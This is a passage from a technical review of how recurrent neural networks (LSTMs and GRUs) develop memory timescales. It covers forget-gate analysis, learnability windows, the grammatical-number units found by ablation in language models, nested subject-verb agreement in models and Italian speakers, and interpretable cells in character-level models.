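| Forget gate | Timescale T (tokens) | Share surviving 20 tokens | Effect of the bias on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.73 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
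| 0.90 | 9.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

Raising the gate from 0.50 to 0.90 makes the effect about 25,000 times as large. For any distance n, the effect is greatest when f = n/(n + 1), where the timescale is about n + 0.5 tokens. A unit therefore learns most easily about distances close to its current timescale, which is a good reason to start with a wide range of timescales.

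A unit can also develop longer memory gradually, because text contains dependencies of many lengths. Learning a dependency over three tokens can raise the unit's forget gate enough for one over ten tokens to have a noticeable effect on training. Error signals can also travel through the outputs of other units, which the calculation leaves out. Vanishing gradients should therefore make long-timescale units harder to learn, but not impossible.

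### How much data a distant dependency needs

Even a tiny signal can guide training if it is consistent, because noise averages out over many examples. In *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Livi (2026) calculates how far back a learning signal can be told apart from noise.

The calculation adds up the strength of the signal in all units at each distance, or *lag*, n. The total, written here as E(n), depends mainly on the gates and on the step sizes that the optimizer uses to change the weights. Livi defines the *learnability window* as the greatest lag n for which

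E(n) > d σ(n) / (N^(1/κ) |m(n)|)

N is the number of training sequences, σ(n) is the scale of the noise, and m(n) measures how well the signal aligns with changes in the network's weights. The constant d sets how clearly the signal must stand out from the noise. The exponent κ is 2 for ordinary Gaussian noise, and averaging over N sequences then reduces the noise by a factor of √N. When extreme values are more common, κ is larger and averaging reduces the noise less.

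If the noise and alignment stay about the same at all lags, the number of sequences needed grows as E(n)^(-κ). With every forget gate at 0.5, E(n) halves with each additional token, so even with Gaussian noise each additional token requires four times as many sequences. Extending the window by ten tokens would take about a million times as much data, compared with only about eight times as much if the gates were at 0.9.

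Detecting a signal is necessary for learning a dependency but does not guarantee it. Livi also measures the window in networks that have finished training. If such a network has short-lived units and a short window, the measurement doesn't show which caused the other, since both depend on the same gates.

### A task that rewards only long memory

Livi tested the theory on a synthetic task without language. The input at each step was 16 random numbers, independent of all earlier inputs. A fixed combination of these numbers gave one value per step, and the network had to predict a weighted sum of the values from 64, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 steps earlier, with some added noise. Livi trained networks of 256 units on 8,000 sequences of 1,536 steps, for up to 1,500 passes through the data.

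Most LSTM units ended up with a timescale of about 2 steps, and a small number formed a long tail. Livi estimated these timescales from how quickly each unit's learning signal faded as the lag increased, a rate that depends mostly on the forget gates in an LSTM.

None of the latest 63 inputs contributes to the target here, so the abundance of nearby dependencies in language can't explain the short timescales. The task also requires more than a few stored numbers, because a network that predicted every target as well as the noise allows would need information about the latest 768 values of the combination, three times as many as it has units. Some short-lived units may help process the current input, but a lack of use for long memory seems unlikely to explain why most units are short-lived. Training can therefore leave most units with short timescales even when longer ones would improve predictions.

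This may be a more serious obstacle in Livi's task than in text. The shortest useful lag is 64 steps, so there are no shorter dependencies for a unit to learn before gradually learning longer ones. With gates at 0.5, the direct signal falls to about 5 × 10^-20 of its original strength over 64 steps. Livi also doesn't claim that the networks fitted the task optimally, and a better-trained LSTM might have more slow units.

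### Why Livi's LSTM and GRU are hard to compare

The GRU developed a much broader range of timescales than the LSTM on the same task, but Livi also gave it a much slower starting gate. The GRU initially kept about 95 per cent of its state at each step, compared with about 50 per cent for the LSTM. Its broader range may therefore not mean that its design makes long memory easier to learn.

The table includes Livi's results with two optimizers. Plain *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, while AdamW adapts the step size for each weight. The starting timescales are calculated from the gate values.

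| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting timescale | 1.4 steps | 19.5 steps |
| Timescale of the combined signal after plain SGD | 1.45 steps | About 19.6 steps |
| Unit timescales after AdamW | Most near 2 steps, with a few much longer | Broad range |
| Average learnability window after plain SGD | 2 steps | 126 steps |
| Average learnability window after AdamW | 768 steps (the longest tested) | 763 steps |

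The windows are for 25,600 sequences. After plain SGD, the signal in both networks decayed at almost exactly the rate set by the starting gates, which suggests that training had hardly changed the gates. Under those conditions, the gates' starting values largely determined the final timescales.

Livi did not tune the training settings, so this is not a general limit of SGD. Mahto and colleagues trained an LSTM for 1,000 passes through the text, using SGD and then a version of SGD that averages the weights. The LSTM's timescales started out nearly identical and spread widely during training.

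Even with AdamW, Livi's LSTM may not have had enough training steps to lengthen the timescales of most of its units. At each step, AdamW usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, which was 0.0002. A forget-gate bias starting at zero would therefore need to move in the same direction for about 21,000 of the run's roughly 31,000 steps to give a timescale of 64. This is only a rough estimate, because changes in other weights can raise the gate faster. But it supports Livi's caution that the LSTM result depends on the setup, including the starting value of the forget gate.

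The AdamW results also show that a few slow units can be enough to keep a learning signal detectable. The LSTM's window reached the longest lag tested even though most of its units had timescales near 2 steps.

### Too little training

Chien and colleagues found that long-timescale units were scarcer in a GRU language model trained for about 10 passes through its training text than in one trained for 30. Validation perplexity was about 350 after the shorter training and 118 after the longer. They infer that long-timescale units formed gradually.

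This fits the idea that units start with short memory, which lengthens during training. But two data points aren't enough to tell whether the number was still rising after 30 passes, and the model was a GRU rather than an LSTM.

Longer training doesn't necessarily make long-timescale units common. The LSTM that Mahto and colleagues trained still had few of them after 1,000 passes through Penn Treebank. But that corpus is small, and more passes may not help a model learn long-distance dependencies if the text has few examples of them.

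### Short training sequences

Most training procedures also limit how far back error signals can travel. Mahto and colleagues trained on sequences of 70 tokens in 95 per cent of cases and 35 tokens in the rest. Their model carried its cell state from one sequence to the next, but in this kind of training, called *truncated backpropagation*, error signals stop at the start of the current sequence.

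Truncation limits learning over long distances much more than over short ones. In a 70-token sequence, an error signal can reach 10 tokens back from 86 per cent of positions, 35 tokens back from half of them, and 70 tokens back from none. Truncation could therefore explain a shortage of units with timescales of hundreds of tokens, but it hardly explains why so few exceed 10.

It is also not an absolute barrier to longer memory. Some units in the same LSTM had gate timescales of up to 150 tokens, and cells in character-level models can hold information for longer than their training sequences. A unit that learns to hold something for 50 tokens may keep holding it for 150 if its gate stays close to 1.

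Khandelwal and colleagues found that effective context hardly depended on how far back error signals travelled. This is good evidence that truncation did not set the memory of the network as a whole, although the number of slow units could have changed without affecting that memory. Livi's LSTM was trained on sequences twice as long as the longest useful lag and still had mostly short-lived units, so short sequences aren't necessary for that pattern.

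### Training on sentences in random order

Gulordava and colleagues trained their word-level model on sentences in random order, so it made sense for the model to clear its state at a full stop. A subject's number or a topic carried over from an unrelated sentence could even lead the model to give the wrong words a higher probability. The Wikipedia test set also consists of unrelated sentences, so Chien and colleagues had to use *Anna Karenina* to measure memory across a full stop.

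Shuffling also limits how useful a very long timescale could be. In a 24-word sentence, a word has 11.5 words before it on average, so a unit that holds information for 100 words would rarely have an advantage over one that holds it for 30. In unshuffled text, the 100-word unit could track a topic over several sentences.

But shuffling doesn't explain why most units lose earlier text so quickly within a sentence. An LSTM can keep information throughout a sentence and erase it at the full stop, because its forget gates respond to the input. Merity-style LSTMs also have few long-timescale units, although Khandelwal and colleagues found that such models use information from several sentences back. Shuffling may reduce the number of very slow units in Gulordava and colleagues' model, but it can't be the general reason slow units are scarce.

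### Which causes have experiments isolated?

The clearest test on a language model is still Mahto and colleagues' comparison of training on Penn Treebank with training on text generated from its word pairs, because only the training text differed. The table lists it alongside the evidence for the other causes.

| Possible cause | Most direct evidence | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|
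| Training text | The same LSTM design trained on real and generated text | The text changes unit timescales |
| Optimizer | The same LSTM design trained with AdamW and plain SGD | The optimizer matters on a synthetic task, with untuned settings |
| Amount of training | A GRU after about 10 and 30 passes | Slow units became more common in one model |
| Starting biases | Livi's LSTM and GRU after plain SGD | Consistent with a strong effect, but the designs also differ |
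| Vanishing gradients | Theory and measurements of trained networks | Consistent with the data |
| Truncated backpropagation | Models trained with different limits | Little effect on the whole network's context; no unit counts |
| Shuffled sentences | Models trained on shuffled and running text | Consistent with the reset at full stops, but the models also differ |

A researcher could isolate the effect of the starting biases by training two LSTMs of the same design on the same text, one with all biases starting near zero and the other with biases spread by Tallec and Ollivier's method. The biases would have to remain free to change during training. If both models ended up with a similar share of slow units, the starting biases would matter little. If the second model kept many more and also predicted the text better, ordinary training must be missing useful long-timescale units because of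 where it starts. Repeating the comparison with shuffled and unshuffled text would show whether sentence order changes the result.

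## How do single units carry grammatical number across a sentence?

In the English model of Gulordava and colleagues, two of the 1,300 units store whether a subject is singular or plural until the verb arrives. Lakretz and colleagues found them by ablation in 2019. Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones, mostly when another noun stands between the subject and the verb. A third unit, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb and has very strong connections to the gates of the other two. No other long-lived units in an LSTM have been explained in such detail, although the evidence for unit 1150's role is mainly the size of its weights.

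### The agreement task

An English verb in the present tense has to match its subject in number, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". Following the test used by Gulordava and colleagues, the model passed if it gave "greet" a higher probability than "greets" after reading "the boys near the car".

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would always fail on "the boys near the car greet", because "car" is singular, and always succeed on "the boys near the cars greet". Sentences whose two nouns differ in number are therefore the real test of whether the model has kept the subject's number.

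Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each combination of structure and number from small pools of words, such as 20 nouns and 15 verbs. They then ablated the units one at a time, repeating the test after each ablation. A dash in the table means accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points.

| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
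| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |

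### What the ablations show

Removing each unit reduced accuracy only on sentences whose subject had one particular number. This is much better evidence that the units carry number than a general loss of accuracy, which could result from damaging anything the model needs. Removing any other single unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance on the sentences with conflicting nouns.

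Removing unit 776 also reduced accuracy on natural text, from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent on a set of sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected from a corpus. Removing unit 988 had no comparable effect on these sentences, so testing on them alone would not have identified unit 988.

The rest of the network may still have some information about number even when accuracy is near 50 per cent. If the other units had only followed the nearest noun, the model would have chosen "greets" after "the boys near the car" every time, and accuracy would have fallen to zero. Something else must have favored the correct form in about half the sentences, either remaining information about the subject or a general preference for one form of certain verbs.

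The intact model handled a plural subject followed by a singular noun better than the reverse. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this is because the plural verb form is more common in English, where "greet" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". A model that had lost track of the subject would then tend to choose the plural. Verb frequency can't be the whole explanation, because in that case losing the plural unit should do little harm, but it reduced accuracy by about 21 points even when both nouns were plural.

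Adding an adverb before the verb lengthened the dependency but raised accuracy, from 92.0 to 99.2 per cent for plural subjects and from 87.2 to 91.2 per cent for singular ones. The number of words between the subject and the verb is therefore not the main difficulty. A conflicting noun seems to cause the most errors when it comes immediately before the verb.

### One sentence through the gates of unit 776

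The table shows unit 776 as the model reads "the boys near the car greet". It describes the typical pattern of the unit's gates, based on averages that Lakretz and colleagues took over all sentences of this kind.

| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | What happens to the stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | Near 0 | Open | The unit clears its old state and stores a negative value for "plural" |
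| near | Near 1 | Slightly open | The value stays |
| the | Near 1 | Closed | The value stays |
| car | Near 1 | Closed | The value stays, and the output gate opens |
| greet | Falls | Opens again | The unit becomes free for the next subject |

The model predicts the verb right after reading "car", so at that step the unit must pass on the number of "boys" without storing the number of "car". It can do both because it has separate input and output gates.

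If the subject is singular, unit 776's input gate stays almost closed and its state remains near zero. Unit 988 does the opposite, storing a negative value for a singular subject and almost nothing for a plural one.

The stored value then has to change the probabilities of the verbs. Each possible next word has a score, to which every unit in the second layer adds its output times a learned weight. Suppose unit 776 has a state of -1, an output of tanh(-1), or -0.76, and weights of -1 for "greet" and +1 for "greets". It then adds 0.76 to the score of "greet" and subtracts 0.76 from that of "greets". The ratio of their probabilities depends on the difference in scores, so this shift of 1.52 multiplies the odds of "greet" over "greets" by e^1.52, or about 4.6.

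These weights are invented, but the real ones are arranged the same way. For both units, the weights to singular verbs and to plural verbs form separate groups with the appropriate signs. Lakretz and colleagues checked two arbitrary units, 651 and 1300, for comparison and found no such separation.

The input gate is still slightly open at the word after the subject, which would be unnecessary in an ideal storage unit. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number. Closing the gate one word late does little harm, because a noun that immediately follows the subject is unlikely to belong to another phrase.

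The delay may also explain why the state of unit 988 falls below -1 before the verb. A single write to an empty cell can't produce such a value, because the product of the input gate and the new content lies between -1 and 1. The unit must either write again after the subject or keep part of its earlier state.

### Ten units that follow the latest noun

Removing one unit hardly affected sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy", so other units must also carry number over short distances. To find this information, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell singular from plural subjects from the network's activity at the subject, excluding units 776 and 988. They then applied the same classifier at each later word in sentences whose nouns differed in number.

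They scored the classifier by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every pair is ranked the wrong way round. The AUC remained fairly high up to the second "the" and fell to zero around the second noun. The network's activity had changed to represent the number of the second noun, which in these sentences was always the opposite of the subject's. If the information about the subject had only faded, the AUC would have fallen to about 0.5.

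Ten units in the second layer showed this pattern individually and also had separate groups of weights to singular and plural verbs. Lakretz and colleagues call them *short-range number units*. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the simple sentences significantly more than removing ten random units, based on 1,000 random sets.

When the model chose the wrong verb, units 776 and 988 almost always held the right number. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units outweighed them, though they report this only as an informal observation. That explanation would fit the effect of the adverb, since the extra word lets the latest noun's influence weaken further before the verb.

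### How unit 1150 controls the number units

Units 776 and 988 need to open their input gates at the subject and close them for other nouns. Which noun is the subject depends on the structure of the sentence, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track structure. They measured structure by counting the phrases still open at each word in a parse of the sentence. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count rises to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are".

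They trained a regression model to predict this count from the activity of all the units. Words later in a sentence tend to be more deeply embedded, so they sampled 4,033 word positions in a way that separated depth from position. On sentences not used for training, the regression explained 85 per cent of the variance in depth. This figure doesn't show how well any single unit tracks depth.

A small group of units had regression weights more than three standard deviations from the mean. Removing the whole group reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, significantly in most conditions (p from below 0.001 to 0.034) and marginally in one (p = 0.052). The activity of most of these units was hard to interpret, but unit 1150 had a clear pattern. Its activity rose from the subject to the main verb and then dropped abruptly, even when two other nouns and two other verbs separated the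 subject from the main verb.

The search for depth, the number of open phrases, could find such a unit because many phrases close at the main verb, where the subject-verb dependency also ends.

Lakretz and colleagues then examined the weights from every unit in the layer to the gates of units 776 and 988. They multiplied each weight by the highest activity of the unit it came from and expressed the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean.

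| Connection from unit 1150 | To unit 776 | To unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | -16.2 | -7.2 |

While unit 1150's activity is positive, it raises the number unit's forget gate, which preserves the stored state, and lowers its input gate, which prevents new nouns from entering. For example, if unit 1150 adds 3 to the forget gate's total and subtracts 3 from the input gate's, and the other influences on each gate add up to zero, the forget gate is σ(3), or 0.95, and the input gate is σ(-3), or 0.05. After the verb, unit 1150's activity turns negative and its effects on the gates reverse, so the number unit can erase its state and store the number of a new subject.

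Gates respond to the units' outputs at the previous word, and the activity of unit 1150 builds up gradually. This could be another reason the input gates of the number units don't close fully until two words after the subject.

The two number units also inhibit each other. The connections between them are positive, but a unit's output is negative when it stores a number, so an active unit tends to close the other's gates. This makes it less likely that both store a number at once.

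The evidence for the role of unit 1150 is weaker than that for units 776 and 988. Its activity has the right timing and its weights have the right signs, but Lakretz and colleagues don't report what happens to the gates of the number units without it. They ablated each unit separately, and removing unit 1150 did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance the way removing a number unit did. Other units may control the gates well enough without it. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) calls the connections from unit 1150 crucial for writing and erasing number, which is a stronger claim than the published ablations support.

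### Do other LSTMs develop the same units?

The 2019 study addresses this only in a footnote, which reports that the key findings also held for models with different random starting weights and training settings. The footnote doesn't give the number of models or any results, or specify which findings count as key.

A follow-up study on Italian, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), provides much better evidence. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues examined the Italian model that Gulordava and colleagues had released, then trained 19 more on the same text from different random starting weights. In 19 of the 20 models, the unit whose removal did the most harm stored the subject's number in the same way as the English units. Its input gate opens at the subject, and its forget gate stays high until the verb.

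The Italian units represent number differently from the English ones. In seven models, a single unit stores both singular and plural, with opposite signs. The state of unit 815 in the released model, for example, is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. In the other models, the unit responds mainly to plural subjects.

In the Italian models, storage of grammatical number is also less concentrated in one unit. The table compares the released English and Italian models on sentences with a conflicting noun.

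| Subject and intervening noun | English: intact | English: one unit removed | Italian: intact | Italian: unit 815 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 48.0% (unit 776) | 94% | 75% |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 54.2% (unit 988) | 98% | 95% |

Removing a single unit did not reduce any of the 20 Italian models to chance accuracy. The researchers therefore ranked the units by how much removing each one alone hurt performance, then removed the top two together, the top three, and so on. For plural subjects, average accuracy fell to chance with two units removed and to about 10 per cent with more. Every model reached chance with fewer than four units removed.

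An accuracy of 10 per cent on plural subjects means that the damaged models chose the singular verb nearly every time. Accuracy on singular subjects stayed higher throughout. The models therefore seem to treat the singular as the default and store mainly plurals. One number unit can be enough for this, since it can distinguish the two cases by being active for plural subjects and inactive otherwise.

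The Italian models also have units for grammatical gender. In Italian, an adjective has to match the gender of its subject, as in "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy next to the mother is handsome"). Removing the top three gender units reduced average accuracy to 56 per cent for masculine subjects and 52 per cent for feminine ones, so neither gender was clearly the default.

The researchers found ten short-range units that store number in the released Italian model, as in the English one. They did not look for a counterpart to unit 1150, which supposedly controls the number units in the English model, because they lacked suitable Italian data.

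### Why the number units appear short-lived in a context swap

Units 776 and 988 had timescales of only about 3 words in the context swap by Chien and colleagues, even though both seem to be obvious examples of long memory. Unit 1150 had a timescale of about 7 words.

The short distances in the agreement task explain some of the conflict. In "the boys near the car greet", only three words separate the subject from the verb, or four with an added adverb. But unit 815 in the Italian model holds the subject's number across seven words in more complex sentences, so a timescale of 3 words probably understates how long such units can hold number.

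One possible reason is that a new subject overwrites the stored number. In the main context swap, the shared text follows ", and", so it often begins with a new clause, as in Chien and colleagues' example, "The girl kicked the ball, and the boy caught it". At "boy", the number unit clears its state and stores the new subject's number. It then holds the same value whatever came before, so the measured difference vanishes within two or three words. The measurement would then reflect how soon the next subject arrives rather than how long the unit can keep a number.

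The verb before the split may also matter. By the time the model reaches ", and", it has usually passed the verb of the first clause, so the number unit no longer has to store the subject's number. The remaining difference may have little to do with grammatical number.

Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis on units 776 and 988, but unit 815 behaves as it requires. In sentences such as "the son says that the boy loves", its activity returns to about zero after the first verb and then rises or falls again to represent the second subject.

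Chien and colleagues' second split point, after the fifteenth token, offers a weak test. It would sometimes fall between a subject and its verb, where the number units should hold their state for longer. Timescales from the two split points correlated strongly, with a few clear exceptions, but Chien and colleagues don't say which units these were. Averaging over arbitrary positions would also dilute the effect.

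A better test would use pairs of openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "the boy" and "the boys", followed by the same long phrase. If the overwriting hypothesis is right, the difference in units 776 and 988 should last until the verb, however long the phrase is. Their measured timescale would grow with the length of the phrase.

Overwriting doesn't explain why unit 1150's timescale is more than twice as long, because a new clause starts a new dependency, which should reset this unit as well. Its activity may depend on how deeply the new clause is embedded in the sentence, and so continue to reflect how the sentence began.

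### Two long dependencies at once

If one or two units store all the long-distance number information, the model should have difficulty when a second subject appears before the first subject's verb. In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues tested this prediction with four kinds of sentence, shown here in English translation.

| Type | Example | Distance between the second subject and its verb |
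|---|---|---|
| Short successive | The son says that the boy loves | Adjacent |
| Long successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | A phrase in between |
| Short nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | Adjacent |
| Long nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | A phrase in between |

In the successive sentences, the first dependency ends before the second begins, so the number unit can handle them in turn. In the nested sentences, the unit has to store the number of "son" across another subject and verb until "avoids". The short-range units can match "boy" to "observes" because no other noun separates them. But in the long nested sentence, "fathers" comes between "girl" and "loves", and the number unit is already storing the number of "son".

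The test used 4,096 generated sentences of each type. The Italian model made almost no errors on successive sentences. On nested sentences, it made more errors when the two subjects differed in number, and the increase was larger for the inner verb than for the outer one. Accuracy on the outer verb was well above chance in both nested types, although that verb is further from its subject.

The exception was the inner verb of the long nested sentences, where the model was wrong more often than right when the two subjects differed in number. If the model had only lost the number of the inner subject, it would be expected to score about 50 per cent. The lower score means that something favored the wrong form, and the number unit is a likely source because it still holds the number of the outer subject.

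### How Italian speakers did on the same kinds of sentence

Lakretz and colleagues then gave sentences of these four types to 61 Italian-speaking psychology students. Each student read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and reported any that contained a mistake. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number, a third were correct, and the rest were fillers, many of which contained other kinds of mistakes. The researchers counted an error whenever a student failed to report a verb with the wrong number.

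The students shared one weakness of the model. In nested sentences, they missed more wrong verbs when the two subjects differed in number, and this effect was larger for the inner verb (p = 0.02 in short nested sentences and p = 0.008 in long ones). If difficulty simply increased with distance, the effect would be larger for the outer verb, since the inner verb is always closer to its subject.

The second prediction failed. In the model, subjects that differed in number caused many more errors when the inner dependency was longer. The students also made more errors with the longer dependency, but the effect of differing subjects did not grow by a statistically significant amount. On the inner verb of the long nested sentences, the model fell below chance, while the students stayed narrowly above it (p = 0.028).

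Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the model and people may differ only in degree. The model can handle one long dependency but not two, while people may handle two but fail at three, as in sentences with several nested clauses. They note that testing this would require further experiments.

The two tests also differed slightly. The model had to predict the verb before reading it, while the students only had to notice an error in a verb they had already read. The students also practiced on 40 sentences and learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas the model had no training on the task. The similar pattern of errors is therefore more informative than the exact comparison with chance.

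### Is the small number of units really the cause?

The failure on nested sentences supports the explanation because the researchers predicted that failure from the ablation results. However, later results suggest the explanation is incomplete.

In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested the English LSTM on sentences such as "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". It was above chance on the outer verb ("are"), but in two conditions it fell below chance on the inner verb ("holds"). In both conditions, the inner subject differed in number from the nouns before and after it.

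The short-range units may help explain this. The table shows what number each kind of unit should hold just before the inner verb, if both work as described.

| Opening of the sentence | Correct inner verb | Units 776 and 988 | Short-range units | Below chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys that the man near the cabinet | Singular | Plural | Singular | No |
| The keys that the man near the cabinets | Singular | Plural | Plural | Yes |
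| The key that the men near the cabinets | Plural | Singular | Plural | No |
| The key that the men near the cabinet | Plural | Singular | Singular | Yes |

The model falls below chance where both kinds of unit would favor the wrong verb form. Where only the long-range units would favor it, the short-range units may compensate. This explanation fits the results, but nobody appears to have tested it directly. One could do so by setting units 776 and 988 to zero just before the inner verb. If they contribute to the failure, accuracy on that verb should rise.

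The English model also unexpectedly made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one in the short nested sentences, the reverse of the Italian pattern. It got the outer verb wrong in more than 20 per cent of cases. This happened even when both subjects had the same number, so a conflict between them can't be the only cause. The model may have trouble recognizing that a second verb is due.

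Accuracy also depends on whether the subject of the inner clause is a noun or a pronoun. Lakretz, Dehaene and King report that the error rate was 22 per cent higher for sentences such as "the boy that the mother likes is smiling" than for sentences such as "the boy that she likes is smiling". Both kinds of sentence have the same number of dependencies, so the number of available units doesn't predict the difference.

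A more serious difficulty is that models without LSTM units fail in a similar way. In the 2022 study, Lakretz and colleagues tested four sizes of the transformer GPT-2. The GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb of short nested sentences, but on long nested ones they fell below chance when a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. Two versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that uses the words after the gap as well as those before it, fell below chance in both conditions where the LSTM failed.

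Below-chance accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model relies on one or two storage units. Transformers might have a comparable bottleneck, or all these models might have learned too little because such sentences are rare in their training text. The ablations remain the main evidence for how the LSTM stores number.

Experiments with artificial languages suggest that training matters as much as the number of units. Lakretz, Dehaene and King describe models trained on languages with controlled amounts of nesting. Some could handle longer dependencies than any in their training text, but none could reliably handle deeper nesting, even those with a built-in *stack*, a memory that retrieves the most recently stored item first.

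Yet the models did well within the depth seen in training, and one LSTM stored the grammatical numbers of several subjects in a single unit. Each subject changed the unit's state by a different amount. To use invented values, the latest subject could set the state to +0.6 or -0.6, and an earlier subject could shift it by +0.2 or -0.2. The four possible states, 0.8, 0.4, -0.4 and -0.8, would then identify whether each subject was singular or plural. Each additional subject needs a finer distinction, which noise destroys more easily. A single unit can therefore track more than one subject if the training text makes this useful, but ordinary English and Italian text seldom does.

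## What do long-range cells in character-level models track?

Researchers have found units in character-level LSTMs that track quotation marks, position in a line, the structure of computer code and the sentiment of a review. The older studies call these units *cells*. The evidence for them is weaker than for number units in word-level models, because researchers identified most of the character-level units by looking at their activity, without ablating them.

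### Units for quotes, lines and code

Karpathy and colleagues trained separate networks on *War and Peace*, which is about 3.3 million characters of almost plain English, and on a sample of Linux kernel source code, which has 6.2 million characters and a strict structure. Using the best LSTM for each text, they colored every character of a passage by one unit's value of tanh(c) and looked for units whose color followed a recognizable feature of the text.

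The last column of the table is an estimate of how long a unit would have to retain information to do its job. Karpathy and colleagues did not measure the timescales of these units.

| What the unit follows | Behavior | Memory the job requires |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | On inside quotation marks | The whole quotation, about 230 characters in one example |
| Position in the line | Starts high and falls until the next newline | About 70 characters in *War and Peace* |
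| Condition of an "if" statement | On inside the parentheses | The length of the condition |
| Strings and comments in code | On inside them | The whole string or comment, sometimes well over 100 characters |
| Indentation of code | Stronger in more deeply indented blocks | Perhaps only one line |

The indentation unit may need less memory than it seems to. Even if a block of code runs for hundreds of characters, the unit can refresh its value from the indentation at the start of each line. A long quotation contains fewer cues that it is still open.

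### How a decaying value can count characters

The line-length unit is unusual because its decay is itself the information. Suppose a newline sets the state to 1 and the forget gate then stays at f. After n characters the state is f^n, so its value tells the rest of the network how far the line has run. How well this works near the end of a 70-character line depends on the timescale:

| Forget gate | Timescale T (characters) | State after 60 characters | State after 70 characters | Difference |
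|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 9.5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.986 | 71 | 0.429 | 0.373 | 0.056 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.009 |

By the end of a line, a unit with a short timescale has decayed almost to zero and one with a very long timescale has barely changed, so the best counter has a timescale close to the length of the line. The unit could also count by keeping its forget gate at 1 and subtracting a small fixed amount at each character, and text colored by its activation would look much the same.

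Position in the line matters because a newline in *War and Peace* usually takes the place of a space. A model that doesn't track the length of the line has to divide its probability between the two at the end of every word. Karpathy and colleagues compared their LSTM with an n-gram model that uses only the last 20 characters, and the LSTM's advantage was among the largest on the newline, the space and the quotation mark.

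### Why a unit can track quotes longer than its training stretches

Karpathy and colleagues backpropagated errors through only 100 characters, yet the quotation unit stayed active through a quotation of about 230 characters. They suggest that such units develop on shorter patterns and then generalize to longer ones.

This is plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every character. To track a quotation, a unit has to switch on at the opening mark, switch off at the closing mark, and hold its state at all other characters. None of these steps depends on the quotation's length, so a network can learn them from quotations of 40 characters. The novel's text uses the same straight mark to open and close a quotation, so a mark's effect has to depend on whether the unit is already on. The gates and the candidate can account for this because they receive the previous outputs.

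The cell's forget gate must also be close enough to 1 to preserve its state over a long quotation. With a forget gate of 0.99, 37 per cent of the state remains after 100 characters but only 10 per cent after 230. With a gate of 0.999, the cell retains 79 per cent after 230. A unit that learned on short quotations could therefore fail on long ones if its gate were slightly too low.

The quotation unit could avoid this decay by renewing its own state. If the forget gate is 0.9 and the unit adds 0.1 at every character while it is on, a state of 1 stays at 1 indefinitely. The unit could then keep track of an open quotation for as long as necessary, even though its gate timescale would be only 9.5 characters. We would have to record the unit's gates to find out whether it works this way.

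The network also seems to learn short patterns first and gradually extend to longer ones. Early in training, its predictions were most similar to those of a small network that uses only the previous character, and later to those of networks that use the previous two, three and then four.

### Does the model's behavior depend on distant structure?

Karpathy and colleagues tested this with closing braces in the Linux code, which can come hundreds of characters after the opening brace. When the braces were at most 20 characters apart, the LSTM gave the closing brace only a slightly higher probability than the 20-character model did. Its advantage grew with distance up to about 60 characters, then slowly declined.

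The result shows that the LSTM uses information from more than 20 characters back, but it doesn't identify the units responsible. It also doesn't prove that the model stores the opening brace, because the indentation of recent lines can show that a block is still open.

The same LSTMs were poor at remembering particular words. A model that failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time the name appeared usually failed in nearly the same way the second time. Karpathy and colleagues estimated that a memory for recent words could remove about 6 per cent of the errors of their best *War and Peace* LSTM. The recognizable units may mostly track simple facts about structure because a single value can record whether a quotation is open, while remembering a name requires storing several letters in order.

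A larger network did not help much with this. The best LSTM had 26 times as many parameters as the smallest and made about 44,000 fewer errors on the test text, but a model limited to the last nine characters could have avoided about 36,000 of those errors. The extra parameters therefore mainly improved local prediction, which is consistent with the small share of long-timescale units in other character-level models.

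### What looking at a unit can miss

In the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) estimates that about 5 per cent of units do something interesting and interpretable. This is not an estimate of how many units are long-lived, because one of his examples, from a Wikipedia model, merely turns off after the first "w" in "www", and a unit with a very long memory might track something no one recognizes.

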